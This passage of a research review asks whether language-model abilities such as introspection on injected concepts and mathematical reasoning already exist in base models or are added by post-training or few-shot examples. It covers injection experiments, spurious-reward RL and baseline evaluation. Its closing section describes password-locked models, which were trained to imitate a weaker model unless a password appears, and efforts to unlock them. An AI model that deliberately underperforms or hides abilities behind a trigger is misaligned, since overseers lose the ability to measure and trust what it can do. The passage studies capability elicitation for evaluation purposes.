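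That result gives some support to the worry about format. A base model arguably treats any dialogue as a story, and in a story about injected thoughts, the AI character may well notice one. The base model already answers in a usable form, but the prompt may not make clear that the answer should be true of this particular trial.

To find out when discrimination appears, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The researchers also trained some copies on 5,000 pairs of responses. Preference training changes the model's weights to make the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely relative to the other. Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate good responses.

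| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|
| Developers' copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' copy after preference training | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned copy, then 5,000 preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Same, with the "better" response picked at random | +0.6 |
| Same, imitating only the better responses | −13.5 |
| Base model, then 5,000 preference pairs | +8.4 |

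The pairs came from an ordinary post-training dataset covering subjects such as code, mathematics and science. They contained no injections, so they can't have directly taught the model what an injection looks like. One pass through 5,000 such pairs seems unlikely to have created a detector from scratch. More likely, the base model's activations already carried usable information about the injection, and preference training either connected that information to the answer or stopped something else from masking it.

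The researchers conclude that post-training developed "gate" features, patterns of activity inside the network that push the model towards "no", and did not merely bring out existing ones. In the post-trained Gemma, many other features respond more strongly as an injection gets stronger, and together they suppress the smaller set of gates. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper's abstract says this circuit is absent in base models, while a later passage says the main gate's response is "substantially weaker" there. The researchers' own brief preference training of the base Gemma produced a discrimination of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's post-trained version.

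Both accounts could be partly right if the signal existed before post-training and the gate developed during it. The search inside the base model also had two limitations. The researchers described the base model's activity using features fitted to the post-trained model, which could miss features that only the base model has. They also searched while the base model was saying yes indiscriminately. If a model isn't detecting anything on a given prompt, a search on that prompt will find little that drives detection, even if the model might detect something on another prompt.

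### What a few-shot run would add

The next step is to run the few-shot control with six complete trials, which would show the base model that its answers should match what happened. Lindsey suggests that in-context learning could plausibly elicit introspection, but nobody appears to have published this experiment on a base model.

If someone ran it and the model discriminated well, that would be a real finding. The text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects a vector on the test trial, so for any strategy that uses only the text:

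P(yes | injection) = P(yes | no injection)

Good discrimination would therefore show that the answer depends on the injected state. It would refute the claim that a base model can't put any information about an injection into words. But, as with the other few-shot successes, it would not show whether the link between the state and the word "yes" existed before the demonstrations.

An experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests how the demonstrations could supply that link. They injected a concept vector into a Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about the injection in the next turn. The model's answers could still differ depending on the injection. So an injection leaves traces in the stored activations, and a model could compare the seventh trial with the traces from the demonstrated trials.

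### A document in place of demonstrations

The same experiment shows another way to deal with a poor prompt, which is to add a document that explains how later tokens can draw on earlier activations and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the average probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is". The document raised that probability from 0.3% to 39.9% with an injection, and from 0.2% to 0.8% without one.

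This is close to the behaviour-only cell in the two-by-two table of prompts. The document describes models that detect injected concepts, but it doesn't show any trials with their answers or explain how an injection changes this model's activations. Six demonstrations could teach the model on which trials "yes" is the correct answer, but the document could hardly do so. The rise is therefore better evidence of a latent mechanism than the same rise after demonstrations would be.

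The argument in the document may not be what did the work, however. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and document, and measured the average of the accuracy on injection trials and on control trials, so that guessing gives 50%:

| Question put to Qwen | Document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it detects an injected thought | None | 50% |
| Same | On how AI introspection is possible | 70% |
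| Whether some concept seems particularly salient | None | 68% |
| Same | Meaningless filler of equal length | 84% |

With the vaguer question, the model did well without any document, and filler text helped it most. Filler made little difference with the question about injected thoughts. Accuracy also reached 84% when the prompt included the introspection document but wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the weights. The model evidently didn't need a correct description of the intervention to detect its effects.

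Including the document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who tested Llama only with the document, because it had helped Qwen, would have concluded that Llama couldn't do the task.

The injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injections. Some of the change in answers about injections may therefore come from the injection unsettling answers the model was unsure of. However, the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which a general disturbance would not explain. It was nearly perfect on "programming" but never chose "cats" or "bread" correctly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that picking the concept shows only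 that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection.

All of these models were post-trained, so the results leave the question about base models where it was.

### Labels computed from the model's own activations

Some researchers have used demonstrations to teach models to report on activations that nobody has altered. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity. The researcher records the activations h(x) while the model processes a sentence x, and measures how far they point in a chosen direction w. Sentences with high values get one label and sentences with low values the other:

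label = 1 if w · h(x) > c, otherwise 0

The model then sees labeled sentences in a fresh prompt and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Li and colleagues found that models could learn to do this for some directions, and concluded that models can monitor a subset of their own activations.

The difficulty is that h(x) depends only on the sentence and the fixed weights. The sentences described everyday actions, some unethical, and one choice of w came from a probe trained to separate the unethical ones. With this w, a label of 1 roughly means wrongdoing. A model can learn from the demonstrations that hating a crying baby gets a 1 and loving it gets a 0, without using any information about its own activations beyond what it needs to understand the sentence. Lindsey briefly raised this objection in 2025.

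*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes two tests of this question. One compared Llama models' predictions about their own activations, along the directions in which those activations vary most, with the predictions of an input-only baseline, a simple classifier that sees only the text given to the model. The classifier used the average of the words' vectors before the network processes them in context. Given the same number of labelled sentences, it matched or beat the Llama models.

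For the ethics direction, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The shuffled probe still gives a direction and assigns every sentence a label computed from the model's activations, but the labels no longer follow anything obvious in the sentence's meaning. This resembles the control tasks for probes described earlier. A model with general access to its activations could in principle learn these labels as well as the original ones, but accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

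The baseline convincingly answers the original claim because it shows that the task can be done without access to the model's activations, though it doesn't show whether Llama did it that way. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret. A direction fitted to random labels may explain very little of the variation in the model's activations, and Li and colleagues had already reported that success depends on how much variation a direction explains. So a model might be able to report some of its states but not this one. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every version of the test must fail.

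Singh and colleagues found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). That study gave models a false statement, for example that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly their activations favoured the remembered answer and the false one. It then used 30 demonstrations to teach the models to report each strength as one of three grades. Gemma 3 27B gave the right grade 48% of the time for the remembered answer and 42% for the false one. An input-only classifier that saw just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picked up something simple, such as how common the names are.

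The belief study also injected a representation of the false answer while keeping the text the same, and the model's reports shifted accordingly. The study argued that a model relying on patterns in the text would not have changed its answer. Singh and colleagues reply that it might have. If the model estimates the grade from its internal representation of "Rome", then altering that representation changes the estimate, just as a different name in the prompt would. Holding the text constant rules out strategies that depend on the words alone, but the model could still be reading the words in the ordinary way, with the injection disturbing that reading.

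Li and colleagues also asked models to control their activations, for instance by writing a sentence that would earn a given label. But a model that has worked out that the label 1 means wrongdoing can write about wrongdoing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes this objection, noting that a third party could infer the targets from the prompt, and redesigns the task to prevent this. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a model gets a score after each sentence and is told to push the score up or down. If another model writes the sentences, the scored model can't be choosing them by consulting its own activations, so any remaining control must come from how it processes them or from what the conversation reveals about the score.

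### Labels that the text can't reveal

Injections offer a cleaner way to teach by example, because the experimenter can choose a label that is unrelated to the words in the prompt. Researchers have tried this on five open-weight models. They injected various concepts at three strengths, and the model had to report only the strength. Every turn had the same wording, such as "On the low-medium-high scale, this is", followed by the correct answer in the earlier turns and a blank in the last. In another version, the model had to report whether the injection was in an early, middle or late layer.

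An input-only classifier would receive the same sentence every time, so its accuracy could be no better than one in three. With enough demonstrations, all five models beat that on the layer task, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were nearly perfect on both tasks. These two also generalised to injection strengths that were not in the demonstrations, with their answers moving from "low" to "medium" to "high" as the strength increased. Qwen mostly generalised to new layers too, while Gemma seldom answered "middle". The other three models did not generalise.

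So the answers must depend on the activations, which is more than the neurofeedback results establish. But the learning curves overstate how much the models learned. The score was the probability of the correct word, and with few demonstrations the models gave much of their probability to openings like "Please" or "Sure". If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.10, the two wrong labels 0.05 each, and other words 0.80, its score is 10%, far below chance. Yet the right label has half of the probability given to the three labels, which is well above chance. Dividing the right label's probability by the total for the three labels would separate learning which words to use from learning which injections are strong.

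A model that learns to report injection strength from a handful of examples may not have had that ability beforehand, even though the signal was certainly present. Suppose the activations contain some quantity that grows with the strength of the injection, perhaps just their overall size. The model could learn from the demonstrations roughly where "low" ends and "medium" begins, and then handle values in between without any standing mechanism for reporting strength. Reversing the rule would help test this too. If the model learned just as quickly that "high" goes with the weakest injections, the link between signal and word probably came from the demonstrations.

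A related task was to summarise a given amendment to the US Constitution, or the next one if the model sensed a named emotion. The researchers injected that emotion in some trials, and a different concept or nothing in others. Gemma-4-31B had some success from the instruction alone, particularly with anger. In-context rule learning can't explain that, since there were no examples. However, an injected "anger" vector may affect the model much as an angry word in the message would, and the model could follow the instruction on that basis without detecting that its activations had been altered.

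### Manipulating the prompt instead of the activations

To test for this kind of confusion, Singh and colleagues ran trials in which only the prompt changed, alongside trials with an injection and trials with nothing. The prompt began with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and told the model to bring up sushi in every response. A model that detects injections as such should not report one in these prompt-only trials.

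When models could report only an injected thought or nothing, several reported an injected thought even though only the prompt had been manipulated. The post-trained Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5% of the manipulated-prompt trials, compared with 10.9% of the injection trials and none of the ordinary control trials. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model had no way to report that the prompt was odd, and claiming an injection let it name the concept, as the prompt had just told it to do.

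A version with three choices removes most of that difficulty, because the model could name the concept after reporting either kind of manipulation. For one wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
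| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model was almost as likely to call an injection a manipulated prompt as to call it an injection, which is fair if the standard is reliable reporting. But the model claimed an injected thought in 40.2% of injection trials and only 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt, so its answers carried some information about which had happened. Part of the difference may be because the injections were more disruptive. In trials where the model reported some manipulation, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. This gap is modest, the results varied a lot between concepts, and the researchers had picked the layer and strength at which the model did best. With the other wording, Llama was near chance.

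Singh and colleagues also make a broader objection that doesn't depend on these numbers. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but they would not call it introspection in the strong sense, which they say requires a system to represent its own states as states. They add that even a model that passed the three-way test might work like this program.

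This dispute is separate from the one about demonstrations. A model has a latent mechanism for reporting injections if training, rather than six demonstrations, connected a crude detector of unusual activations to the answer "yes". The mechanism is latent even if it is unimpressive as introspection. A model could fail Singh and colleagues' standard whether training or the demonstrations made the connection.

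Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have replied to part of the criticism. They say they claim only that a model can report interventions, which is less than Singh and colleagues demand, and that they don't know whether the signal they found would distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. They also dispute the negative result for Qwen2.5-72B. The model almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' test, but in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test its accuracy was 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with any of the documents they tried. This looks like another false failure caused by the prompt.

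### Detecting that something happened, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large post-trained models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

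The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If detection involved reading the injected concept, one would expect the wrong guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect an anomaly and then guess the concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at many layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This fits their account, because continued injection by itself pushes the model towards the right word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

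To report whether a concept was injected, a model needs only a signal such as "something is unusual", which carries little information about the concept itself. A base model could most easily learn to use this kind of signal from demonstrations, because it would be the same in all three demonstrated injections even if the concepts were bread, justice and volcanoes. Testing the model on a new concept would therefore do little to distinguish a latent mechanism from a rule learned in the prompt.

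Changing the question might reveal more. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen, during an injection, whether another model had been injected, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. At one layer where the yes rates for the two questions differed, a strong injection still led it to say in 29% of usable answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so they consider the effect real at that layer, but a good part of the yes rate clearly didn't depend on what the question asked.

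A few-shot test on a base model could use the same idea. After six trials that ask "Do you detect an injected thought?", the seventh could ask "Is this a control trial?" If a thought is injected in that trial, the correct answer is no. A model that has only learned to write "yes" when its activations look unusual will answer yes, while one that connects its state to the meaning of the question will answer no. Passing would not prove that the connection came from training, because a capable model might learn from the demonstrations what state "injected" refers to and apply that to the new question. A model might also fail only because it copied the earlier trials and did not use the new wording, so the researcher would need to check that it follows such a change on questions it can certainly answer.

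## Could base models already reason, or do the examples show them how?

Base models learn from text that contains a great deal of step-by-step reasoning and very little about injected concepts, so it is more plausible that they could already reason than that they could already report an injection. Researchers have had two debates about whether base models can already reason. The first was over abilities that seemed to appear only in large models. The second, since 2025, is over whether reinforcement learning teaches base models to reason or brings out reasoning they already had.

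### Emergent abilities without demonstrations

An ability is usually called emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and its appearance could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers often measured such abilities with few-shot prompts, which include demonstrations of the task, so Lu and colleagues (2024) tested which abilities remained without the demonstrations.

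According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and separated the effect of demonstrations from that of instruction training. Without demonstrations, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. Those two tested knowledge of Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities depended on in-context learning, and that instruction training improved scores without producing genuine reasoning.

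On the two exceptions, the models can't have learned a rule or copied answers from demonstrations, because they were given none. The poor scores on the other 20 tasks don't rule out any of the three explanations, because removing the demonstrations removed the answer format as well as the rule. Lu and colleagues used lenient scoring that accepts a correct answer in different words, but this can't help when a model doesn't give an answer.

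Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that this is a basic problem with base models. A wrong answer can be a good continuation of a question, because textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. They also argue that a right answer can be a by-product of a simpler habit. Given the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a model that names whichever letter has appeared only once will write "C", the valid conclusion. This habit would be latent, since no demonstration taught it, but it wouldn't be a mechanism for logic.

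Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) followed up on Lu and colleagues' work in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-trained 90 models and compared them with their base versions. With demonstrations, the base models did well on largely the same tasks as the instruction-trained models did without them. Perhaps demonstrations and instruction training bring out the same latent abilities. But a rule that is easy to pick up from a few examples may also be easy to learn in training, so the correlation doesn't exclude in-context rule learning.

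Berti and colleagues reply to Lu and colleagues that newer models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, have made the old results less relevant. Language models can now clearly solve hard problems without demonstrations. But these newer models had a lot of further training after the base stage, and their success doesn't show what that training added.

### Why the baseline decides the matter

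In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In early 2025 DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned at length and often checked its own work.

Researchers usually measure what such training achieved by subtracting the base model's score from the trained model's. Suppose the base model scores 45% and the trained model scores 75%. If a better prompt would have raised the base model to 65%, 20 of the 30 points could have been gained without training.

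Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt matters for two base models that the Chinese company Alibaba had built for mathematics. These are their average scores on five sets of maths problems:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
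| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model got its best score without any demonstrations, so that score can't have come from learning a rule from examples or copying them. A researcher who started from DeepSeek's template would have credited the trained model's entire score to reinforcement learning.

But these models may not be typical. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers put questions and answers together in the pretraining text, which would make the models behave like chat models from the start. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers because of synthetic text in their training data.

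DeepSeek-V3-Base was closer to a pure base model, since it was the least likely of the models tested to answer a question given on its own. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 maths problems using DeepSeek's template, which includes an instruction to reason before answering but no solved problem. Some of its responses included self-checks, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." These can't have come from demonstrations or from the later reinforcement learning. They may not have helped, though, since in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which wrote them more often, responses with self-checks were not necessarily more accurate.

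### What a worked solution shows

A worked solution to a maths problem shows where to put the answer, but it also shows the reasoning written out in steps, and sometimes checked. A base model might be able to do every step yet not tend to write them out without an example. A few-shot gain could then come from learning the answer format, from writing out the steps, or from mathematics the model picked up from the examples.

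Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that answer layout explained a surprising amount of the apparent benefit of worked examples. They tested instruction-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the response instead. Under that scoring, eight worked examples beat none. When the researchers scored the boxed answer, the prompt without examples did best.

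After the scoring was corrected, worked examples still helped older and weaker models, such as LLaMA 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every prompt already told the model to reason step by step, so the examples helped in some way beyond that instruction. Eight examples are unlikely to have taught arithmetic, but they may have shown these models how to break up a problem. The stronger models' zero-shot scores show that they did not need to learn the method from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues also tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 as examples, but the Qwen2.5 models did not pick up R1's self-checking. All the models had instruction training, so a base model might respond differently.

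An older experiment comes closer to separating the habit of reasoning in steps from the mathematics. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gave models worked examples of common-sense questions and then tested them on arithmetic. The examples helped a lot when the arithmetic questions were multiple-choice, like the examples, and much less when the answer was a plain number. They can't have taught the models any arithmetic, so the gain must have come from the layout or the habit. The instruction "Let's think step by step", with no examples, worked better in both cases. Since this prompt doesn't show the models how to reason in steps, its success is good evidence that they already had the habit as well as the arithmetic.

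### Rewards that teach nothing

If reinforcement learning teaches a model mathematics, the rewards should have to be correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They trained copies of the model with different rewards:

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
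|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Chosen wrong answers | +24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain must already have been in the model. Part of it was the model's habit of writing Python code, which it had no means of running. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share with code above 90%.

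Shao and colleagues produced much of the gain without training. When they made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. A prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, two points below the score after training with random rewards. With the Latin text, the share of answers that the scoring program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Assuming that it could read every correct answer, accuracy among the readable ones rose from about 63% to 82%, so format can't be the main reason for the gain. The Latin text contained no solved problems or instructions, so rule learning and copying can't explain this gain either.

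Random and wrong rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. The Python opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score fell, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its responses but did better when it didn't. Nearly all its gain from training came from problems where it stopped writing code.

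In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.1 has limits at 0.08 and 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Once a token passes a limit, the method ignores rewards that would push it further out but still follows those that push it back. Clipping therefore restrains common tokens when they fall but not when they rise, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average, though some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes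 how varied a model's outputs are.

### Understated baselines and remembered answers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on spurious rewards. They report that most of these papers gave the models much lower scores before reinforcement learning than the developers or standardised tests had found. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. Their remedies include better prompts, more accurate extraction of answers and a few demonstrations of the answer format.

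Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper by Shao and colleagues, puts the proper baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. It estimates that this cuts the gain to about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for wrong ones and 5 for random ones, and leaves no gain from rewarding any boxed answer. These estimates assume that the better test would not also have raised the trained model's score. Shao and colleagues' results give the assumption some support, because three prompts with different starting scores led to similar scores after training. So correct rewards probably did add something that the prompts had not brought out, and most of the gain from random rewards was an artefact of the low baseline.

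Trained models' scores can also be wrong. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested several trained models under the same conditions. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics exam, one small model scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%, while a larger model scored 51.6% instead of 50.0%.

They also tested whether the models were remembering answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it gave the right final answer to 58.0% of them. A small Llama model got 2.8% of the same shortened problems right. Qwen got none right on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model. The AIME is much harder than MATH-500, which may explain some of that difference, but answering so many incomplete questions is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems before.

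Ruling out pattern matching in the prompt does not establish that a model can reason, because memorised answers can be latent too. They are in the weights before any demonstration, just as a method for solving equations would be. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate shortcuts based on memory, but it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Memory of particular answers can't explain that, though a memorised method for each type of problem could.

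New problems are the better test, because spurious rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, compared with about 10 points on the 2024 exam.

### Sampling a base model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found a way to test base models that needs no demonstrations. They left them out deliberately, because examples might affect the reasoning. Instead they let each model try a problem up to hundreds of times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

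pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% of the problems on average and the trained one 54%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 92% and the trained one 60%.

The real curves crossed in the same way. On every maths benchmark that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. By contrast, training on answers from a stronger model extended the range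 of problems that a model could solve, so comparing models over many attempts can reveal an added ability.

With this many attempts, a model could reach some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six problems from the 2024 AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so these successes rule out in-context rule learning and copying more clearly than any few-shot result could.

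Tu and colleagues describe several replies. Some researchers count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and by that measure reinforcement learning often adds more. Others report that longer training, with changes to keep the model's answers varied, produces solutions that sampling the base model doesn't. The dispute continues in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026), whose title states the opposing view. Tu and colleagues accept that the training works, but would treat claims of new reasoning as provisional until researchers give the base and trained models the same number of attempts on problems they haven't seen.

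Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the solution in about 1% of attempts, and it has a 77% chance of completing it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model will complete the solution in 67% of attempts. Someone could say that the base model could already solve the problem, or that it could already do the steps but training made it reliable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would eventually contain a solution, so success after many attempts isn't enough to define an ability. But success within a few hundred attempts, with the reasoning checked, still seems to be good evidence that the base model could already do the steps.

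### Reasoning directions in base models

Two studies from 2025 looked for reasoning steps inside the network. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B that caused backtracking when added to a reasoning model derived from it, but not when added to the base model itself. So the representation came from pretraining, but its link to the behaviour apparently came later. The same might be true of a base model that registers an injection but can't report it.

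Venhoff and colleagues went further in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They added steering vectors for different kinds of reasoning step to base models at chosen moments. This recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models, while steering only 12% of the tokens and changing no weights. The base model had no demonstrations to copy and had to carry out the steps itself. But the experimenters used a reasoning model to decide which kind of step came next. As with activation patching, the intervention supplied some of what the base model might lack, in this case the choice of when to use each kind of step.

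*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that post-training also creates new attention heads for reasoning. Training on another model's solutions activated many heads that were inactive in the base model, while reinforcement learning activated relatively few. The evidence that these heads matter is mixed. Switching them off lowered a small model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, which is about one question, but raised a larger model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also compared the models on differently worded openings, so some heads may have been active only because the text differed.

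### The comparison still missing

None of these studies separates what worked solutions show from what reinforcement learning adds. A researcher could do so by giving one base model the same new problems with each of four kinds of prompt: the best available template without examples, examples with only final answers, worked solutions that go straight to the answer, and worked solutions in which the writer catches and corrects a mistake. The examples should come from another subject so that they can't teach the mathematics. The reinforcement-trained version would get the same problems, with the same number of attempts in every condition.

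The researcher would also have to count useful self-checks, which turn a wrong answer into a right one, because a model can write "wait" without finding anything. Suppose the base model made useful checks in 2% of attempts with the bare template and in 30% after straight solutions. No example would have shown it how to check, so a latent mechanism would be the likely source. If useful checks were absent from hundreds of attempts under the first three prompts but common under the fourth, in-context rule learning would become a serious possibility. If the base model matched the trained one at every number of attempts under the fourth prompt, it would be hard to argue that reinforcement learning had taught the model anything that a few examples could not bring out or teach.

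## How can one check that the test itself works?

A few-shot test can pass a model that lacks the latent mechanism or fail one that has it. To measure how often each error happens, a researcher can run the test on models already known to have or lack the mechanism. For example, the researcher can train the mechanism into one copy of a model and use an otherwise identical copy without it as a known-absent control. The test's false-positive rate is the share of known-absent models that pass, and its miss rate is the share of models with the mechanism that fail.

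Suppose that 90% of models with the mechanism pass the test, but so do 60% of those without it. If a new model is equally likely to have the mechanism or lack it, a pass raises the probability that it has the mechanism from 50% to only 60% (odds of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 1), and a failure lowers it to 20% (odds of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 to 1). Calibration measures these pass rates, which the earlier Bayesian examples had to assume.

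The rates also depend on the pass mark. Suppose the researcher counted any discrimination above 0.3 as a pass, and raising the mark to 0.6 lowers the two pass rates to 70% and 20%. The test now misses more mechanisms, but a pass raises the probability that a mechanism is present to 78%.

### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Adding it restores the good answers, so the researcher knows the ability is still in the weights. Later researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), also studied models locked this way.

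Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if a prompt can bring it out without effectively supplying it. A French–English dictionary in the prompt of a translation test, for example, would effectively supply the ability.

They then tried to restore the locked abilities by fine-tuning without the password. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked maths solution, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. If that is right, tests with one-word answers, like the injection test, may have higher miss rates than tests with long answers.

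Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four main tasks. Those answers were mostly poor, so they can hardly have taught the model the tasks. Training on them probably just weakened the lock, much as random labels can help a model that can already identify the right answer.

These results concern fine-tuning, and there is little evidence on demonstrations in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough on MMLU. But they had trained the MMLU lock using prompts that included a correctly solved example, so the model had been trained to give weak answers after a correct one. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how often demonstrations miss an ability that nobody has hidden. On the other hand, they made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, and they consider these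 models a poor fit for testing prompting methods. A few-shot miss rate measured on these models could be too high or too low.

### Models with nothing to unlock

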